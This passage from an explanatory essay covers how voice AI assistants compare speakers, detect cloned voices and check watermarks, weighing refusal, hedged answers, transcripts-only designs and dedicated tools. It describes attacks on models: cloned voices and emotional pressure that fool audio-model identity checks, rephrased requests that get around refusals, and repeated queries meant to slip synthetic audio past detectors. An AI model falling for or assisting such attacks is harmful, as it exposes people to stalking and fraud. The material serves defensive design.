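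It is harder to avoid storing a voiceprint. If the husband asks ten hours later, the assistant must still have the morning's recording or a numerical description of the voice, and either could serve as a voiceprint. The developer could delete whichever was kept along with the secret and never use it for any other comparison. This would limit the risk of tracking, but a law such as Illinois's might still require a signed release, even from a guest.

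A stalker could also misuse the protection to identify an anonymous speaker. He could play the assistant a recording in which that speaker mentions something private, then another in which a known person asks about it. If the assistant reveals the information, the two voices probably match. Suitable recordings would be hard to find, and free verification software would work better, but the assistant's behaviour can reveal the result of a voice comparison even if it never reports a match. Limiting the feature to live speech would help if the assistant could reliably detect playback.

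A developer can still have the assistant refuse direct requests to compare two uploaded clips. This rule would restrict what users can find out about other people but let the assistant compare voices internally to protect someone. OpenAI already allowed one such comparison when it checked GPT-4o's own speech against the chosen preset voice.

*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks an assistant to order a birthday present and keep it secret from their daughter. The other parent may be allowed to know, so the assistant has to recognise the daughter, not just notice that the voice has changed. It might recognise her from the conversation if someone calls her by name.

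In the benchmark's English scenes about withholding information from a particular person, Gemini 3.1 Pro met every requirement 85.4% of the time. It scored 66.8% across all the English scenes, which also test things like who may authorise a purchase. Even with accurate transcripts, the strongest models made mistakes about who could know or decide what, so better voice comparison would not prevent every error.

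A household could instead enrol its members. *Homebot* (2026) describes a home assistant that can optionally compare each speaker's voiceprint with samples from the household. Its planned memory would keep personal preferences separate from shared information such as device names. Enrolment lets the assistant recognise the daughter reliably, but it requires lasting voiceprints, including a child's, and doesn't help a guest who hasn't enrolled. Wang and colleagues object to enrolment partly for this reason. They also argue that separating users' histories would make a shared assistant less useful, though a shared memory like Homebot's would reduce that problem.

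### What a cloned voice does to the protection

If someone else can produce the woman's voice, a match is no longer evidence that she is speaking. Her husband probably has years of voicemails and videos he could use to clone it. If he plays a good clone to the assistant, even an accurate comparison may return a match, and the assistant would then tell him about the appointment. Voice logins at banks have the same weakness, but a bank can also ask for a PIN, while a kitchen assistant usually answers straight away.

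*AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 audio-language models against impostors. In some tests, the impostor used emotional pressure, such as sounding distressed, to get past an identity check. The closed models rejected nearly all of these attempts, while the open models accepted almost half. Background noise made little consistent difference.

Cloned voices that gave the correct passphrase succeeded much more often. On average, both closed and open models rejected fewer than half of them, although the GPT-4o models rejected most of them and the Gemini 2.5 models accepted most of them. Stricter instructions made the models more resistant.

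These tests measured only how often a model rejected impostors, so GPT-4o's good result doesn't show that it could tell a clone from the real person. Li and colleagues recommend combining future models with components that are better at speaker verification and deepfake detection.

A voice assistant would need both speaker comparison and deepfake detection, because only deepfake detection could expose a good voice clone. A developer that bans both would leave the assistant without either protection. Even together, they could fail if a husband recorded his wife asking about her plans and played the recording to her assistant, since the voice would match and the speech would be genuine.

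Voice comparison is therefore better at stopping a curious child or guest than a husband willing to clone his wife's voice. If an assistant promises to keep a secret "between us" and the promise persuades her to mention the lawyer, she could be worse off than with an assistant that says it can't tell people apart.

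## Choosing between refusing, hedging, answering and using a separate tool

Developers have options besides banning voice comparison or trusting whatever the model answers. From least to most disclosure, they can withhold the voice audio from the model, train the model to refuse, have it explain another way to check, let it give a hedged answer, send the audio to a dedicated tool, or give full results only to approved users. One product can combine several of these, for example by refusing to name speakers but offering to check a clip for a watermark.

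### Keeping the voice from the model

The most restrictive option is to give the language model a transcript and no sound. He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Model Hears You*, argue that many products should work this way. They rely on the principle of least privilege, which dates back to at least 1975 in computer security. Under this principle, each part of a system gets only the access and information it needs. A PDF reader doesn't need the microphone, and a bank teller who can see a customer's balance usually can't see their credit history.

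By this principle, an assistant that just carries out spoken commands needs only the words. An app that teaches pronunciation also needs the sound, but not the student's age or identity. A developer should therefore ask first whether the product needs the sound, and then which features of it.

He et al. also question why developers gave models the audio itself. End-to-end models first became popular for images, where a written description leaves out too much detail, and developers then applied the same design to speech. There is little systematic evidence of how much ordinary voice products gain from it, apart from faster replies.

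The main advantage of giving the model a transcript instead of relying on it to refuse is that no prompt can make it reveal information about a voice it never received, but it can still guess a speaker's identity from the words. The transcription software also processes the voice, and the company may keep the recording, so the speaker is well protected only if the company restricts those parts of the system too.

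The drawback is that the assistant can't tell when a child is asking about a power drill, or check a voicemail for signs of cloning. If a family relies on it for that, it has too few privileges to do the job.

In an earlier version of the paper, He and colleagues respond to the possible objection that training a model to refuse improper requests is simpler than redesigning the system. They reply that users can easily get around current refusals. This is a good reason not to rely on refusals alone, but a refusal that stops most casual users still has some value, especially in a product that needs the sound.

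The other objection is that models that process images pose similar risks, so there is no reason to single out audio. They answer that sound is easier to filter, because a transcript removes the voice and keeps the words, and that people can switch off a camera more easily than they can avoid speaking to a voice assistant. The point about filtering is convincing for transcripts but less so for partial filters, because the features that a pronunciation tutor needs also reveal the student's accent. Rahman and colleagues could sometimes link a speaker's recordings even after anonymisation software had altered the voice.

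He and colleagues suggest several ways to build partial filters. A developer could disguise the voices in the training data so the model doesn't learn to link them to names, or strip identifying features from the sound before the model receives it. The developer could also use speech codes that separate the words from other features of the sound, and give the model only the codes it needs. These are still research proposals for audio-language models.

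A simpler compromise is to add speaker labels to the transcript. In *Azure Real-Time diarization*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, Khinevich (2025) asked how to replace labels such as "Guest-1" with speakers' saved names. A volunteer moderator replied that the live transcription tool is designed to give only generic labels, and suggested letting people claim a name when they first speak. The language model then receives labels showing which remarks came from the same person, but no recordings of their voices.

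Speaker labels may even help a model keep secrets. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash was much better at this with labelled text than with audio. But those labels were correct, and a real labelling tool would sometimes confuse people with similar voices, such as two sisters.

### Refusing and suggesting another check

If the model needs the audio for other tasks, the developer can train it to refuse certain questions about the recording. This protects people who don't want a stranger to identify them and prevents confident wrong answers from a model that can't do the task. Refusal training fails when a user rephrases the request, as when Ren and colleagues asked how many people were speaking. It also fails when the model refuses harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

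A refusal should at least give the right reason. "I can't reliably compare voices" might lead the father to look for a better tool, while "I'm not allowed to compare voices" could make him think that using a tool would be improper.

A bare refusal doesn't help him decide what to do about the voicemail. The model can tell him to call his daughter on the number he already has, or to contact someone likely to be with her. This advice discloses nothing about either voice, so giving it to a stalker is as safe as refusing. Calling a known number could also have exposed the Fideuram fraud.

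The advice takes time to follow and can fail if the daughter doesn't answer. Asking the caller a personal question is a weaker check, because a scammer may have found the answer online or tricked the daughter into giving it. A code word is better, but only if the family agreed on one before the call.

### Giving a hedged answer

A hedged answer gives the model's best judgement and how likely it is to be wrong. It is useful only if it includes an error rate from recordings like the user's, not just a caveat such as "I could be mistaken".

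In Thebaud and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o had an equal error rate of 38.9% on a list that never paired a man with a woman. At the threshold where its two error rates are equal, it accepts 61.1% of same-speaker pairs and 38.9% of different-speaker pairs. If the father starts with even odds that the voice is his daughter's, a "yes" raises the probability only to 61%. An honest reply would give that figure and add that a good clone might pass too, and he would probably call her anyway.

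Hedging can therefore protect users from relying too much on a poor model. It does much less to protect the person they are asking about, because a stalker can act on a 61% chance as easily as on a certainty. He can also combine answers from different pairs of clips. If the errors were independent, ten "yes" answers would multiply the odds of a match by 1.57^10, or about 91. Real errors would overlap, so he would gain less, but judging each answer separately could miss this risk completely.

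### Safe completions and yes-or-no questions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method intended to be more flexible than a choice between complying and refusing (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). Earlier training taught models to answer or refuse depending on whether they judged the request harmful. Training now focuses on the content of the reply. In one of OpenAI's examples, about igniting fireworks, the model can withhold the exact figures and still direct the user to safety guidance.

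During training, each reply gets a score for helpfulness and a score for safety, and the reward is one multiplied by the other. A reply can earn credit for helpfulness by offering a safe alternative as well as by doing the task. Here is how this might work for the question "Are these two clips the same person?", with invented scores:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
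| "Yes" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| No verdict, but advice on how to reach the daughter | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The third reply scores highest, which seems right for the father. But if the grader rated the safety of "Yes" at 0.7, the model would learn to give that verdict. The method rewards the best reply under a safety policy, so the developer still has to decide how dangerous a voice comparison is.

Safe completions work best when a model can leave out the dangerous part of an answer and keep the rest. A yes-or-no answer can't be divided this way, and "probably yes" helps a stalker almost as much as "yes". The same answer is also harmless to give the father but dangerous to give the stalker, so a grader who sees only the reply can't tell the two cases apart.

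The method better suits some other questions about voices, such as who is speaking in a clip, where the model can withhold the name and still summarise what the person said. If the user asks whether a clip is synthetic, either verdict is usually safe as long as it is accurate, so a grader should give a confident guess a low score for helpfulness, even though it answers the question.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

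A model can also help with a suspected fake by checking the file for a record of its origin rather than judging how the audio sounds. One such record is a watermark, a faint pattern that a generator adds to the sound.

In a simple textbook watermark, which is cruder than commercial ones, the generator makes a secret list of +1s and −1s, one for each measurement in the recording. It adds a tiny amount to the sound where the list has a +1 and subtracts it where the list has a −1. The detector multiplies each measurement by the matching number in the list and adds up the results. These mostly cancel out unless the audio is marked, in which case the tiny changes all add up in the same direction.

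Suppose the watermark's changes are one hundredth of the sound's typical size. Ten seconds at 16,000 measurements a second gives 160,000 measurements, so the watermark adds 1,600 to the total, while chance typically shifts it by about 400 in either direction (the square root of 160,000). For one second, the watermark adds 160 and chance typically shifts the total by about 126, which is too close to tell apart reliably. Short clips are therefore harder to check, as are clips that have lost part of the pattern to compression or editing.

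Signed metadata is the other kind of record. The software that makes or records a file attaches a statement of its origin and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the statement and whether the file has changed since. Content Credentials, the main standard for this, can also describe recordings made without AI, so they can support a claim that a recording is real. But a signature from a recorder shows only that the device captured the sound, which could have been a cloned voice playing through a loudspeaker.

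Uploading a file or changing its format can remove its metadata, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A watermark is part of the sound, so it is more likely to survive.

By late 2026, members of the public could use several tools to check audio:

| Tool | Whose audio it can recognise | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google's | About 10 audio checks in 24 hours, with each file under an hour |
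| SynthID Detector | Google's and its partners', including OpenAI's and NVIDIA's | Open to everyone |
| OpenAI's checker | OpenAI's | Public web page, plus a service for developers that takes clips of up to 60 seconds |

The figures for the Gemini app come from Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, as it stood in August. The app could also read Content Credentials, but it detected SynthID watermarks only from Google's own tools. Google's separate detector covers more companies, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as a partner joining soon. So a clip from OpenAI could get no result in the Gemini app and a positive result in the separate detector.

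OpenAI's web page also accepts images and PDFs. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the company's developer service checks audio only for SynthID, not for signed metadata. That service isn't eligible for OpenAI's option to keep no customer data, which matters to a journalist who has promised to protect a source.

### What a missing watermark shows

If a tool finds no watermark, the clip could be a real recording. It could also come from a generator that doesn't add watermarks, an older version of one that now does, or a watermarked file that someone has edited heavily. OpenAI tells developers not to treat this result as proof that a human made the content, or even that OpenAI's tools didn't make it.

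Google is less careful. It tells users that an image or video without a SynthID watermark wasn't created or edited by Google's AI, though it acknowledges on the same page that the watermark may not be detectable after many alterations.

A user may learn little from a check that finds no watermark. Suppose half of the suspicious clips people check are fake, 20% of the fakes come from generators whose watermarks the tool recognises, and the tool finds 90% of those watermarks. It then catches 18% of the fakes. Out of 1,000 clips, 910 show no watermark, of which 410 are fake and 500 are real. A clip with no detected watermark therefore has a 45% chance of being fake, compared with 50% before the check. Among scammers' clips, the share with a watermark the tool recognises is probably lower than 20%.

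Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence, but only that a company's AI made or processed at least part of the file, not that anyone intended to deceive. If an editing tool adds a watermark to everything it cleans up, a dishonest manager could run a genuine recording of himself through it and then claim the watermark proves the recording is fake. The original file would help settle the matter.

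A chat assistant can also mix a detection tool's result with its own judgment. When the Gemini app checks a video, it can report which seconds of the soundtrack carry a watermark, but Google says the app also uses "its own reasoning" in the reply. If a user reads "No watermark found, and the voice sounds natural", the first half comes from a test and the second may be a guess. The app should present the two separately.

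### Dedicated tools and approved users

A dedicated tool gives the user a better judgement of the audio than most audio-language models can. The tool can use a measured threshold, and the language model only has to explain the result. This setup costs more to run, and it sends a voice to another system and perhaps another company. The language model can also misreport the result by presenting a weak score as a confident conclusion.

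A developer can reduce misuse by limiting the tool to people who have enrolled. Microsoft's instructions for a call-centre product, *Enroll customers in biometric authentication using Nuance Gatekeeper (preview)*, have staff ask for explicit consent before recording a customer's voice and give customers a way to decline. Microsoft's *Guidance for integration and responsible use with Speaker Recognition* recommends asking people to read a set text when they enrol. People who read it aloud are more likely to know they are being enrolled, and nobody can enrol them from an old recording of ordinary speech.

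Microsoft also screened the companies that used its speaker recognition service, starting at its launch in November 2021 (Adeogba, *Announcing General Availability of Speaker Recognition*, 2021). At one stage, only companies that worked directly with a Microsoft account team could use the service, and only for the purpose they had registered (Microsoft, *Limited Access to Speaker Recognition*). Microsoft later paused all new registrations.

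An approval process lets a developer ask about consent and purpose, but it shuts out people without an institution behind them, such as a father, a freelance reporter or a defendant. It also depends on approved customers keeping to their stated purpose and on the supplier staying in business.

Using a separate tool has been a problem because large vendors have been leaving the market. According to Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, Microsoft's service was due to close in September 2025 and Amazon's Voice ID in May 2026, and Google removed references to its Speaker ID product from its website in July 2025.

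The companies have said little about why. Matt Smallman, a consultant whom Mitchell interviewed, thinks that voice biometrics was a marginal business for all three and needed more hands-on support than they usually provide, and that the risk to their reputations grew as synthetic speech became harder to detect. He says that Amazon's and Google's products lacked the fraud watchlists and synthetic speech detection that big banks need. Amazon's product did have both, so he may have meant that Amazon's versions weren't good enough. His explanation is plausible, but it is an outsider's opinion.

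When a service closes, the companies using it also have to decide what happens to the voiceprints. AWS's *Amazon Connect Monthly Newsletter* (2025) said callers would have to enrol again if a company moved to Pindrop, but Biometric Update reported that companies could transfer the data. Enrolling again is inconvenient for callers, but it gives them another chance to refuse.

Microsoft has continued to develop voice recognition for specific products. In 2025 it introduced new controls for voice recognition in meeting rooms, which is off by default and requires consent, according to *Manage voice and face recognition for rooms (MTR-W/MTRA) via device settings* (2025). In August 2026 it announced voice enrolment and verification for its call-centre software. *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) gave 15 September as the date for general release, while a notice Microsoft published a day later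 gave 31 August as the date for a public preview. Both dates are less than a year after the planned retirement of Microsoft's general service.

### A father checks a ransom call

Suppose the father receives a ransom call instead of a voicemail. The caller says the father's daughter has been kidnapped, and the father hears a voice like hers crying for help. He uploads the recording with an old family video and asks whether the voice is really hers.

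Comparing the voices won't answer his question, because a good clone should match. Deepfake detection is more relevant, but its two possible results aren't equally useful. Suppose 95% of such calls are fake and a detector catches 95% of fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of real recordings. Out of 10,000 calls:

| Detector's result | Fake calls | Real calls | Share of results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
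| "Fake" | 9,025 | 25 | 99.7% |
| "Real" | 475 | 475 | 50% |

A "fake" result would give him a good reason not to pay, but a "real" result would be wrong half the time and might lead him to pay. Even if the speech is human, it could come from an accomplice who sounds like his daughter.

Giving him a result could help, because he may not be able to reach her and the caller may be demanding money within minutes. A correct warning could save him thousands of pounds, and few people have a better claim to check this voice. But the detector would wrongly label 25 of the 500 real emergencies as fake, and a parent who believed the result might not call the police. An untrained audio-language model would make far more errors than this detector.

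The assistant should first tell him to contact his daughter or someone near her, and to call the police whatever the recording sounds like. If it has a detector with known error rates on phone calls, it can then report an alarm as a warning, but it shouldn't present the lack of an alarm as a sign that the call is genuine. If it has no such detector, it should say that it can't tell whether the call is genuine.

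### A bank checks an enrolled customer

A bank customer who has enrolled their voice and wants to make a payment has agreed to have it compared with the recording on file, and the bank knows whose voice to expect. A rule against all speaker verification would block a use the customer asked for.

A bank shouldn't rely on a language model to verify a caller's voice. It can send the audio to a dedicated verification system and a deepfake detector, and give the model only a transcript and the results. This follows the principle of least privilege and prevents a caller from changing the results by persuading the model. The payment system should enforce the results itself, so that the model can't approve a transfer after a failed check.

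A voice match alone should also not be enough to approve a risky payment. If a clone passes the voice check 40% of the time and a thief can obtain the customer's one-time passcode 2% of the time, a bank that requires both would let through 0.8% of attempts, provided the two are independent. They might not be, since a scammer who can imitate the bank may persuade the customer to read out the code.

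Some banks may reasonably drop voice checks and use only passcodes, which AWS suggested as one alternative to Voice ID. They would have no voiceprints to store or lose, and in this example the thief's chance of success would be 2%. But a passcode is little help to a customer who has lost their phone, and a voice check can catch a thief who has stolen it. A bank that keeps voice checks should let customers choose another method.

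### A stranger asks who is speaking in a leaked clip

If a user uploads a leaked recording of an unknown person criticising their employer and asks for the speaker's name, the model should decline to identify the speaker by voice. It can still transcribe the clip, repeat a name that someone says in it, or explain how to look for the original source.

A model that names the wrong speaker could harm someone who has nothing to do with the recording, and accuracy varies a lot between speakers. When GPT-4o answered in He and colleagues' tests, it named Donald Trump correctly every time but the poet Ocean Vuong only 11.5% of the time. Naming the speaker correctly could do even more harm if that person is a whistleblower.

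There is a good case for an exception when the speaker may be powerful, because refusing to help can protect the speaker more than the public. For example, if a newspaper receives a recording in which a minister appears to accept a bribe, readers have a strong interest in knowing whether it is real, and the minister has a strong reason to deny it.

But the newspaper already suspects the minister, so it doesn't need a model that can name any voice. A forensic examiner can compare the clip with his public speeches and test it for synthesis, and an approved service could offer newsrooms the same checks. These checks limit the search to one person and provide a score that others can challenge, although a small newspaper may struggle to get access to them. A public assistant could also allow comparisons with well-known politicians' speeches, but it would have to rely on the user to supply a genuine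 speech and not a recording of a colleague labelled as the minister.

### A user submits many versions of one synthetic clip

The last user asks whether a clip is synthetic, changes it slightly, and asks again. Each answer would be acceptable by itself, but together they can help the user find a version that passes as real.

If each change independently has a 2% chance of getting the clip past the detector, the chance that at least one version passes is 18% after 10 attempts and 87% after 100. A limit of 10 checks a day, like the one in the Gemini app, would spread 100 attempts over ten days, unless the user had several accounts.

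OpenAI strictly limits the rate of watermark checks and bans repeated queries meant to remove or evade a watermark. Organisations can apply for higher limits. A deepfake detection service could adopt the same rules, and could also look for near-identical uploads and return the first one's result for all of them. A forger could get around this by making larger changes, but those are more likely to spoil the voice.

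The user may have a good reason for sending so many versions of the same clip. A researcher might be testing whether compression fools the detector, as Sharma and Wang did, and a newsroom might have collected copies from several websites. Refusing both would make weak detectors harder to expose. The service could offer ordinary users a few checks without precise scores, and full scores to researchers who explain their project and agree to report the weaknesses they find.
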